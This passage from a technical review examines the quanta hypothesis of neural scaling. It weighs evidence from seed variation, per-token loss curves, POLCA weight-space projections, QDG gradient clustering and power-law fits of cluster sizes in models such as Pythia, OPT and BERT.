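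A third experiment was closer to ordinary language modelling. The group took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero because they did not produce valid answers, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, every run scored at about the guessing level or higher.

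The split at 10% also appeared in the loss. Zhao's group applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, and found that a single-peaked distribution would produce such a departure with probability below 0.001. Overall training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, as the quanta hypothesis predicts for a sum of many skills. The MMLU result is the best evidence here of a discrete skill in a real language model, although the skill seems to be mainly answering in the required format, and the models were relearning after partial damage.

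Two clusters of scores don't always separate models that have a skill from models that lack it. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move the first one. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, but some always followed the wrong one. Three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy and applied neither rule consistently. This doesn't fit well with the idea that all models work through the same list of quanta, since models of the same size learned different rules.

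### The same skill at different times

Seeds also affect when a model learns a skill. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the fifty Pythia runs on simple skills such as repeating a sequence of digits, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people receives something. They used one prompt per skill and looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's top prediction.

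All ten runs at 160M and all ten at 410M learned to repeat the digits, but some of the smaller models never did. The point at which models learned the skill varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the individual runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. They regard this as support for the quanta hypothesis. Saphra's objection has less force here because Baherwani and colleagues tested skills that earlier research had already identified and did not search millions of curves for abrupt changes. They attribute the differences in timing to the initial weights, but the PolyPythias seeds also change the data sequences.

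One of their results fits the hypothesis less well, because different examples of the same copying task jumped at different times within a single run. If copying were one quantum and nothing else mattered, they should have jumped together. The examples did rely on some of the same attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In the seven 410M runs that could copy every example, the 16 most important heads for a pair of examples overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance. Baherwani's group suggest that a model may learn the copying mechanism once but learn separately when to apply it, which would make these tokens polygenic.

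The order in which models learn skills may vary less between seeds than the timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes with three seeds each. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but models always learned easy tasks before hard ones. Timing is fairly stable for some skills, though. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point at which induction heads formed varied little across three seeds.

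### The weak quanta hypothesis

Michaud's 2026 essay also set out a more modest position, the weak quanta hypothesis, under which models learn only some subtasks discretely. This fits the results from the retrained 160M models better, since some cliffs reappeared with a different seed but many did not.

The weak version explains less. The 2023 derivation of the scaling curve treats all of the reducible loss as a sum of jumps. If models learn many subtasks gradually, the smooth decline in loss on those subtasks needs another explanation, and a complete list of quanta would describe only part of what a network does. The weak version is also much harder to refute, because a single subtask that models reliably learn all at once is nearly enough to establish it. It is more useful to ask how much of the loss such subtasks account for.

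Studying only tokens chosen for their sharp drops in loss can't settle that question. Answering it would require a random sample of tokens, many runs at one model size, and a count of the tokens whose losses form separate clusters across runs, weighted by how much each token contributes to the mean loss. This would still give only a minimum, because the losses for a token that depends on fifty quanta would form a single cluster.

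## Loss on single tokens during training

Checkpoints give a closer view of learning than a series of model sizes. They follow a single network, so a drop in loss between two of them can't come from a difference in seed. They are also much closer together, and late in training, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints differ by less than 1% in how much text the model has seen.

The resolution is worse early in training. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, although the amount of text a model has seen doubles over that interval. It has only four checkpoints from step 256 to step 2,000, the period in which runs with different seeds grow less alike.

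Michaud and colleagues measured per-token losses for the four smallest Pythia models at 143 checkpoints each. As training went on, the models had near-zero loss on a growing share of tokens, as larger models do. Mean loss fell as a power of the number of steps, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. The theory predicts 0.077, so these models improved more slowly than expected, whereas the networks in the sparse parity experiment improved faster. Small models may run out of capacity before training ends, which would flatten their loss curves late in training. These results are averages and distributions, so the evidence on the shapes of loss curves for single tokens comes mostly from other models.

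### Tokens that drop, drift and get worse

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked predictions of about 102,000 tokens from books during the training of six models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (1 divided by the probability the model gave the token), then sorted the tokens into those that were still improving, those getting worse and those that had settled. About 40% fluctuated too much to fit any group.

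Tokens that had settled in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after 10% of training had also settled in larger models, but tokens that had settled in the largest model were often still improving in smaller ones. Models of different sizes also made similar predictions once they had reached the same overall loss. Both findings fit the Q Sequence, in which larger models learn quanta further down the same list. But they provide little evidence about discreteness, because a straight-line fit can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one.

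The tokens whose loss rose are harder to reconcile with the theory, because in its simple version learning a quantum never raises the loss on any token. For many of the tokens whose loss rose while the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained, the loss in larger models rose and then fell. Xia and colleagues found no common feature in these tokens' parts of speech or positions.

One plausible explanation for rising loss on some tokens is that models replace crude rules with better ones that happen to fail on those tokens. Suppose that "of" makes up 3% of all tokens but almost never follows "very". A model that knows only overall frequencies has a loss of about 5 bits when "of" does follow "very". Once it learns which words go together, it might give "of" a probability of 0.01% there, which raises the loss to about 13 bits even though the model has improved overall.

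There is good evidence that models go through such stages. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different initial weights and data orders. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the loss on a million tokens that the models had not trained on. Around step 1,000, the models' predictions most resembled overall token frequencies. They then came to resemble predictions based on the previous token, then the previous two, three and four.

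In these runs, the loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and many of these jumps recurred in all five runs. Each run used a different random order of text, so a jump that recurs partway through training can't be due to the documents the model had just been trained on. Chang and colleagues concluded that some learning depends on what the model has already learned. This partly answers Saphra's objection, since chance alone would not put a jump at the same point in all five runs.

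Their measure of similarity is less convincing as evidence about jumps. A typical token's curve was closer to the same token's curve from another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens, but two curves can be close just because they end at the same loss. The group also smoothed each curve into 25 segments of about nine checkpoints each, so a fall that looks sudden may have lasted several checkpoints.

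An early drop in loss also does not always mean that a model has learned to predict a token. Chang's group counted a token as learned once its loss was halfway between the level of random guessing and its lowest value. By that measure, some very improbable tokens were among the first that the models learned. For 89% of the 122 such tokens that the group examined, the loss reached its lowest value in the first 1,000 steps and then rose substantially. For 96%, the models never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

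Wang and colleagues have since followed single tokens through a much larger run, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. They fitted each token's loss with the same S-shaped curve they used for model size, allowing it to rise as well as fall. When they sorted the tokens into 40 groups by the midpoint of the main change, the average shape of the change was nearly the same in every group. In another experiment, they gave more weight to samples whose tokens tend to be learned in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. The midpoints are therefore useful for judging when a model is ready to learn a token. But they would be just as useful if the learning were gradual, and averaging over thousands of tokens hides any small steps in individual curves.

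Even a clean drop in loss shows only when a skill begins to affect predictions, and the network may have started learning it earlier, as in Barak and colleagues' parity experiments. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that networks formed intermediate features before their loss on the task fell at all. Removing individual features damaged performance, so the networks needed them.

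### A sudden drop tied to syntax

Sometimes a breakthrough affects so many tokens that the mean loss drops noticeably. Induction heads produce the best-known example in ordinary language models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied another example in BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained it with three seeds, and each time the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

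To see what the models were learning, the researchers measured how well they could recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the models' attention. In BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This structure appeared abruptly at the start of the drop in loss, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Shortly afterwards, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. The drop therefore included at least two changes, first in the models' internal structure and then in their grammatical judgements.

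The timing alone doesn't show that the attention structure caused the improvement, and the two were not correlated across seeds. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. Models trained with this penalty throughout never showed the sudden improvement on BLiMP. This is stronger evidence than the timing, although the penalty may also block other uses of those words.

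Other results show that the skill interacted with other things the model learned. Under the penalty, an earlier drop in the loss appeared at about step 6,000, which the researchers attributed to an alternative strategy that grammatical attention normally suppresses. Penalising grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000, though the advantage faded with longer training. The simple quanta theory doesn't allow for such competition, because it assumes each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount whatever else the model has learned.

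The change was still abrupt when the researchers used continuous measures rather than a pass-or-fail score, and when they plotted it against the overall size of the weights rather than training steps. But it is unclear whether grammatical attention counts as one quantum, since it involves several heads and many grammatical relations.

### Splitting each token's loss by direction

Chen's group knew which skill to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tried to find breakthroughs without choosing the skills in advance, including any that aren't visible in a token's loss. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), treats a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and POLCA estimates how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement in a particular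 direction.

At regular intervals during training, the researchers first found the direction in weight space along which the slope of the mean loss changes fastest, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. These directions are leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The researchers expected them to mark boundaries between different kinds of example. Some directions only capture the weights swinging back and forth, so the method discards any along which the mean loss rises over the whole of training.

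For a token x and a direction b, the estimated change in loss between checkpoint t and the next is

POLCA(x, b; t) = ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + h̃(x, b, t)

θₜ is the weights at checkpoint t, ∇L(x; θₜ) is the gradient of the loss on token x at those weights, and the angle brackets give the part of a vector that lies along b. The first factor is the rate at which the token's loss changes along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. If the loss falls by 3 bits per unit of distance and the weights move 0.1 units, the method attributes a fall of 0.3 bits to b. The last term, h̃, is a small correction for the curvature of the loss.

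The token's projected loss along b is the sum of these changes since the start of training. The method then drops tokens whose projected loss rises and groups the rest by the shape of their curves, using a standard clustering program that leaves outliers ungrouped. It does this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters. This makes POLCA better suited to polygenic tokens than a method that assigns each token to a single group.

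### Tests on arithmetic and on Wikipedia

The researchers first tested POLCA on a task with known skills. They trained a transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 test sums. Every digit requires adding the digits in one column, and some also require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. The researchers wanted to see whether clustering would separate digits that need a carry from those that don't.

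| Curves used for clustering | Carry digits in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss on each token | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Clustering the raw losses separated the digits by column but not by whether they needed a carry. For random numbers, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits need a carry, so a purity of 51% is hardly better than sorting by column. The purest POLCA cluster was 97% carry digits and contained about 74% of the carry digits that the program had not excluded as outliers.

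This comparison somewhat favors POLCA. The researchers report the purest cluster from any of up to 50 directions, whereas raw loss gives only one set of clusters. They also chose the directions and clustering settings partly because they worked best on this task. Random directions achieved 90%, so most of the gain in purity came from splitting the loss at all rather than from choosing high-curvature directions.

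That choice matters much more for hidden breakthroughs, which are the part of the result that bears on quanta. The researchers located the breakthrough in each curve f with a formula from Chen's group:

break(f, Δ) = the time t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The break is the point where the slope increases most, measured over intervals of 100 steps. A cluster had a hidden breakthrough if its average break came after step 1,000, when the mean loss had already levelled off. With high-curvature directions, 35.5% of clusters had one.

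The formula locates a bend but doesn't test whether it is sharp. Even a gentle curve has a point where its slope increases most, and for a falling loss that point is where the fall levels off. The 35.5% therefore shows that many clusters had their main bend late in training, when the raw loss appeared flat, but not how many changed abruptly.

For ordinary text, the researchers trained a transformer with about 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the mean loss rose. For each cluster, a program searched for one or two parts of speech that described at least 70% of the examples, either at the predicted token or at one of the three tokens before it. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with such a label. The researchers then read the ten most typical examples and refined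 the labels by hand.

One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases in lists. Along that direction, the loss on one group tended to fall when the loss on the other rose, as if there were a trade-off between them. By contrast, clustering the raw losses found only the simple skill of completing nouns that span several tokens, and it found no breakthroughs except very early in training.

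The English result is good evidence that POLCA finds groups with something in common, though its strength depends on how often random groups of tokens would pass the same labelling test. It is weaker evidence of sudden learning, because the curves shown are selected examples. The labels also favour grammar, so they would miss a cluster that depends on a fact or the topic of the text.

### Could the projection itself produce the steps?

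Splitting a smooth change into directions can create steps that are not in the original. If someone walks east at a steady speed and then turns north, the distance travelled east rises and then stops, while the distance travelled north stays at zero and then starts to rise. Both rates change abruptly at the turn, although the walker's speed does not. The distance travelled towards the north-east rises steadily throughout. Similarly, if training moves the weights mainly in one direction for a while and then in another, the projected losses can have steps even if the model's skills improve evenly.

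The test with random directions partly addresses this concern. Random directions produced late breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters, so projection doesn't create them automatically. But a random direction among 9 million dimensions mixes a little of everything the model learns, so the loss along it should look smooth whether or not the underlying skills are discrete. A better control would apply POLCA to a task that a network is known to learn gradually and count the breakthroughs it finds.

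It is also unclear whether each direction corresponds to one skill. The researchers acknowledge that a direction may combine several concepts, and that directions not at right angles to one another might separate concepts more cleanly. *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) reports that in networks trained on several tasks, directions taken from weight updates were no better than random ones at indicating where features were forming, while directions taken from each task's own gradients worked well. POLCA does use a separate gradient for each token. But the 2026 study also found that confining training to three directions sped up delayed generalisation, whichever three were used. So a direction can be a useful sign that a feature is forming even if the network could have learned the feature another way.

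POLCA is also hard to scale up. Its estimates are most reliable when the weights move little between checkpoints, and finding high-curvature directions in large models takes a lot of compute. The researchers measured the arithmetic model at least every 20 steps and the Wikipedia model every 200, whereas Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Applying the method to larger models would probably require new training runs with more frequent checkpoints, as well as a less compute-intensive way to choose directions.

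A stricter test of any proposed set of quanta is to rebuild the model's behaviour from them. Minniti and colleagues did this for a transformer that converts numerals into English number names. They identified candidate quanta from its checkpoints and combined them into a simpler model that reproduced much of the transformer's behaviour. Number names follow a short list of rules, so this result is only a first step towards doing the same for ordinary text.

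## Clustering tokens by gradient similarity

To group tokens by the mechanism a model uses to predict them, Michaud and colleagues compared the tokens' loss gradients in a trained Pythia model, a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). Loss curves are not enough for this, because a model can improve on two tokens at the same time but predict them in different ways. A token's gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss on that token. If two predictions use the same module, the weights in that module should have similar gradients for both tokens, while weights in modules that neither uses should have gradients near zero.

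### When similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism

Each weight matrix in a network multiplies an input vector h. For one matrix at one position in the text, the gradient combines h with an error vector δ, which records how the loss would respond to changes in the matrix's output. Cosine similarity measures how well two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For two such gradients it is

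cos(g₁, g₂) = cos(h₁, h₂) × cos(δ₁, δ₂)

A full gradient sums many of these terms over positions, but the product is enough to show how the comparison can mislead. The error vectors start from the model's output, where the gradient pushes up the score of the correct token and pushes down the others. Two tokens with the same correct answer therefore tend to have similar error vectors in the last layers, whatever computation produced the predictions. Suppose that two contexts produce inputs with a cosine of 0.5. If the answers match and the error vectors have a cosine of 0.9, the gradients have a cosine of 0.45. If the answers differ and the error vectors have a cosine of 0.1, the gradients have a cosine of only 0.05.

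Clustering can also wrongly separate uses of the same skill. Copying, for example, can produce any token in the vocabulary, so two uses of it may have very different error vectors.

Gradients also show which weights could still change the loss, which may not be the weights that produced the prediction. Minniti and colleagues give a reason to expect gradients to align during learning. In their approximation, one training step lowers the loss on example x by η⟨gₓ, g⟩, where η is the learning rate, gₓ is the example's gradient and g is the mean gradient over all examples. Examples that need the same missing skill push the weights in a direction that builds it, so they reinforce one another in proportion to how common they are. The argument assumes that unrelated examples contribute almost nothing in that direction. It applies only indirectly to QDG, which compares tokens the model already predicts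 well.

### The procedure, with four tokens

QDG starts from a set of tokens, each with its preceding context. For each token i it computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the weights and divides it by its length:

ĝᵢ = gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖

The cosine similarity of two tokens is then the dot product of their normalised gradients, Cᵢⱼ = ĝᵢ · ĝⱼ. QDG converts this to an angular similarity between 0 and 1:

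Ĉᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(Cᵢⱼ) / π

Finally, spectral clustering treats the tokens as points joined by links of strength Ĉᵢⱼ. It uses eigenvectors of a rescaled similarity matrix to give each token a few coordinates, so that strongly linked tokens are close together. A simpler algorithm, k-means, then uses those coordinates to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

An imaginary model with three weights is enough to work through the steps. Token A is the "5" that follows "2, 3, 4", and token B is the "9" that follows "6, 7, 8". Tokens C and D are line breaks in two documents with a fixed line width. Let their gradients be

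- A: (3, 4, 0), with length 5, which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B: (8, 6, 0), with length 10, which becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 2), with length 2, which becomes (0, 0, 1)
- D: (0, 3, 4), with length 5, which becomes (0, 0.6, 0.8)

For A and B, the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. That corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the angular similarity is 1 − 16/180, or 0.91. The six pairs are:

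| Pair | Cosine similarity | Angular similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| C and D | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and D | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| B and D | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.50 |

If we ask for two clusters, the eigenvector that separates them gives A, B, C and D coordinates of about 0.95, 1.00, −1.27 and −0.83. The number sequences end up in one cluster and the line breaks in the other. D depends on the second weight, as A and B do, but the final grouping doesn't show this overlap.

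Unrelated gradients have an angular similarity of 0.5, since only exact opposites have a similarity of zero. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, a token in a cluster of 25 might have a similarity of 0.9 to each of the other 24, for a total of about 22. Its similarities to the 9,975 tokens outside the cluster would total nearly 5,000. Spectral clustering can largely discount a uniform background, but noise in thousands of weak similarities could hide a small cluster.

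### What the settings select

Michaud and colleagues used 10,000 tokens from the test set of the Pile and the smallest model in the Pythia suite, which has 19 million parameters outside the embedding tables. They chose a small model to limit memory and computation. Even with this model, storing one gradient per token takes about 760 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, and there are some 50 million pairs to compare. The clusters therefore come from a very weak model, and a sample of this size will miss most rare skills.

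They kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, which the model predicted with a probability above about 90%. A model can't have a mechanism for a prediction it fails to make, and the group expected low-loss tokens to be monogenic more often than others. But a token can also have a low loss because the model has learned all of the many quanta needed to predict it. The filter also selects easy predictions, whereas most of the mean loss comes from hard ones. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 99.9%, the error at the output is about a hundredth as large as at 90%. Normalising the two gradients to the same length gives them equal weight, although the direction of the smaller one depends on which wrong answers share the last 0.1%.

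Michaud's group left out the gradients for the embedding tables because the tables are large and their gradients might reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation in between. This only partly solves the problem of shared outputs, since the error vectors in the remaining layers still depend on the correct token. It also excludes nearly three quarters of the model's parameters, so a skill stored mainly in these tables, such as completing a common word pair, could be hard to detect. The group also left out layer-norm parameters, which rescale activations, because they had carried less information about clusters in toy experiments.

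Another filter removed tokens that the model could predict by copying. The researchers dropped an example if its last three tokens, including the one to predict, had already appeared together in the context. Such tokens are common and might have crowded out other skills, and QDG had trouble grouping them in early experiments. The filter was crude because it missed copying that relies on a shorter match. More importantly, it removed many examples of one of the best understood skills in language models because QDG handled them badly. This difficulty would be expected if the gradients reflect the output token as well as the mechanism.

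The researchers also chose the number of clusters, 400, which gives an average of 25 tokens per cluster. Spectral clustering produces as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the data contain that many. The researchers tried other values when they studied cluster sizes.

### What the clusters contained

Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters showed a coherent skill. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the correct tokens were different numbers but the rule was the same. Another contained line breaks in text with a limited line width, which the model can predict only by tracking the line's length at least roughly. The correct token in this cluster is always a line break needed because the line is near its maximum width, whereas a line break at the end of a paragraph would have a different reason.

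Most clusters consisted of examples with the same correct token. When Michaud's group read the examples, they usually found a common reason for the prediction beyond the shared token. The evidence would be stronger with a count of coherent clusters and a comparison with a simpler method, because sorting confident predictions by the correct token and the word before it would also produce many groups that look coherent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is less favourable than the original paper and describes the results of such searches as often not matching interpretable skills.

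The group repeated the procedure on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories, again with 10,000 tokens and 400 clusters. They allowed losses of up to 1 bit, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of at least one half. Many clusters captured stock patterns, such as "time" after "Once upon a", a comma after an opening phrase like "A few moments later", or the quotation mark that begins a character's speech. In a more interesting cluster, the model had to choose a noun mentioned earlier in the story, such as "letter" at the end of a story about a letter from grandma. The correct nouns differed, so a shared output can't explain the whole cluster.

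QDG also passed a partial check on multitask sparse parity, where the subtasks are known. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But this test is much easier than language, because each input marks its subtask with a control bit and ordinary text has no such label. The first-layer weights attached to a control bit have a nonzero gradient only when that bit is on, so the gradient identifies the subtask regardless of what the network computes.

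### One cluster per token

The most serious problem with QDG is that it puts every token in exactly one cluster, which makes sense only if the tokens are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues called this assumption "likely unrealistic", and their scaling curves suggested that most tokens are polygenic.

If a prediction uses k independent skills equally, and the gradients for different skills are at right angles, then its gradient has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with the gradient for a token that uses only one of those skills. With two skills, the cosine is 0.71 and the angular similarity is 0.75, so the tokens are still strongly linked. With fifty, the cosine is 0.14 and the angular similarity is about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 of unrelated tokens.

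Polygenic tokens can also produce clusters that correspond to no single skill. If every token in a text requires two of three skills, tokens that require the same pair have identical gradients, while tokens that share only one skill have gradients with a cosine of 0.5. Clustering would naturally produce three tight clusters, one for each pair. Each cluster might look coherent to someone reading the examples, but it would be a combination of quanta. In text with many skills, the possible combinations far outnumber the skills, so counting clusters could greatly overstate the number of quanta.

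One remedy is to let a token belong to several groups, as POLCA does in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. Another is to describe each gradient as a sum of a few shared parts.

### Gradient clusters in larger models

Researchers have since applied gradient clustering to much larger models, mostly to improve fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a narrower set of examples. They usually reduce the computation by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The gradients then cover only the added parameters, and each one is computed over a whole answer instead of a single token.

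In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For 500 pairs of sentences, they found little correlation between text similarity and gradient similarity. They then clustered 12,000 examples of finance, stories, code and mathematics by gradient, and trained a separate set of LoRA matrices on each cluster. A small program chose which set to use for each new question.

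With Llama-2-7B, this gave 59.1% accuracy on the mixed data. Clustering by text embeddings, which represent meaning, gave 53.3%, and random clusters gave 38.3%. A single set of LoRA matrices trained on everything scored 48.1%. Gradients therefore contained useful information that the text embeddings lacked. But the method found only seven clusters, and some mixed code with finance or mathematics. Such broad kinds of work presumably each need many quanta. On a mathematics benchmark, accuracy stopped improving beyond five clusters. This is weak evidence about the number of skills, because finer clusters also leave less training data for each set of matrices.

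Gradient clusters need not correspond to skills, even when they are stable and easy to recover. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes an experiment that used Qwen2.5-1.5B to compute gradients for mathematical solutions written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The gradients were clustered without information about which model had written each solution, yet the clusters matched the writer almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 98.7% (a combined measure of missed and false assignments). Both writers were solving mathematics problems, so the clusters may have separated their styles, their methods or both.

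### Splitting gradients into shared parts

Sparse dictionary learning allows for more than one skill per example. It looks for a fixed set of directions, often called atoms, such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates each gradient. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) applied it to Google's open model Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 instructions and answers. Rosser first rescaled the gradients so that a few directions in which the loss is unusually sensitive wouldn't dominate, then extracted 500 atoms.

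Rosser checked whether each atom reflected something real by averaging the cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 examples that used it most. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5, and 43 scored above 0.1. The best five corresponded to short factual questions, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting items into categories. Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures. Even among the better atoms, grammar correction appeared three times and code generation five times, so the atoms don't form a clean list of separate skills.

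Rosser also tested five atoms by moving the model's weights along them, which the original QDG study did not do. Moving the weights along one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way reduced it to zero. Another atom stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in half of its answers. This shows that the directions causally affect behaviour.

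However, Rosser compared the results with the unmodified model, not with random directions or ordinary gradient clusters. Random directions matter as a baseline because a large enough change to the weights can suppress almost any behaviour by damaging the model, and at high strength the yes-or-no atom did make the answers incoherent. The coherence score that Rosser used to rank atoms was also a poor guide to their effects, since the atom for bulleted lists scored only 0.103.

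A related method has worked best on networks whose computations were known in advance. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, looked for directions in weight space such that each gradient could be reconstructed from only a few of them. They used the gradient of the difference between the model's output on one example and its output on another chosen at random. In small networks built to perform several separate computations, the directions closely matched those computations. They then split one attention block of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model into 100 directions. Most seemed interpretable, such as one that was active where "you" follows "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and they judged the directions by reading examples, without a baseline.

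### A closer successor for single tokens

The work closest in aim to QDG, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measurement. Gordon and colleagues studied 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an even smaller model than the one in the 2023 study. They made many small random changes to the weights and recorded how closely changes in each attention head's behaviour tracked changes in the loss on a given token. Tokens with similar patterns across the heads should depend on the model's components in similar ways. In an idealised case, this measure is formally related to gradient similarity.

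Their clustering program searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to the rest. Unlike QDG, it could leave out a token that belonged to no tight group, and it did not fix the number of clusters in advance. It found 510 clusters. In a random sample of 30, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

These clusters are better evidence that the groups reflect more than a shared output. Asterisks that meant multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that marked italics, and an opening bracket in "f(x)" was separate from one in a list of options. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. About half of the clusters, 259, also matched features that another method found in the activations of Pythia-70M.

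Gordon and colleagues found that the groups also held together in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas random sets of tokens did not separate from the rest. But when they searched the larger models afresh, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. One would expect more if larger models have more quanta. They suggest that the measurements become noisier in larger models and that tokens may respond to more patterns at once, which would blur the groups. Each token can belong to at most one cluster, even though their theory treats every token as a mixture of patterns.

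None of these checks shows directly that the members of a cluster share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) comes closer by testing clusters on new examples. It groups examples by attribution, an estimate of how much each component contributes to the output, and then finds a circuit, or small part of the network, for each group. When it was applied to GPT-2 on a mixture of examples from several known tasks, each cluster contained only one task. Each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on some held-out examples and poorly on others. The same test on QDG's clusters would show whether a circuit found from some of a cluster's tokens also explains the rest, and whether it fails on tokens that have the same output for another reason. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already automated part of this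 work by finding circuits for thousands of automatically discovered behaviours, including clusters obtained with QDG's technique.

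## Power-law tests of the distribution of skills

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which implies that cluster sizes should fall as rank^(−1.083) if the clusters QDG finds are quanta. The theory also determines how the data exponent relates to the parameter exponent, which can be tested without clusters.

### The exponent of 0.083

The figure of 0.083 comes from fitting a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to the mean losses of the study's six smallest Pythia models. It is close to the 0.076 that OpenAI researchers found for their own models in 2020.

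A straight line on these axes implies that the loss would approach zero. The theory's power law applies only to the reducible loss, so the fit should include the irreducible loss as a floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same six points with a floor. The exponent nearly doubled, which puts it at roughly 0.16, and the mean squared error fell almost tenfold. An extra free parameter always improves a fit, but if the points were a straight line plus random noise, adding one would reduce the mean squared error by only about a quarter on average.

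With this change, the theory implies that halving the reducible loss would take about 76 times as many quanta, instead of 4,200 times. The predicted slope for cluster sizes changes much less, from −1.083 to about −1.16.

The exponent also depends on which parameters researchers count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites one study in which including the embedding parameters raised the exponent from 0.135 to 0.366, and another in which including the output layer raised it from 0.072 to 0.152. Michaud and colleagues left out the embedding tables, although the theory's argument about capacity gives no reason to exclude them.

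### Measuring the cluster sizes

A rank-frequency plot shows cluster size against rank, with the largest cluster at rank 1 and logarithmic scales on both axes. If the sizes follow a power law, the points form a straight line whose slope is the exponent. But the curve also depends on the number of clusters, which the user of QDG chooses. With 200 clusters the curve ends at rank 200, and with 1,000 the program may have to split some of the larger groups. Michaud and colleagues therefore plotted curves for many numbers of clusters together and measured the slope of their envelope, the outer edge that the curves jointly form.

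Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with both −1.08 and −1.16. Some of the individual curves had a sag and a steep drop instead of being straight.

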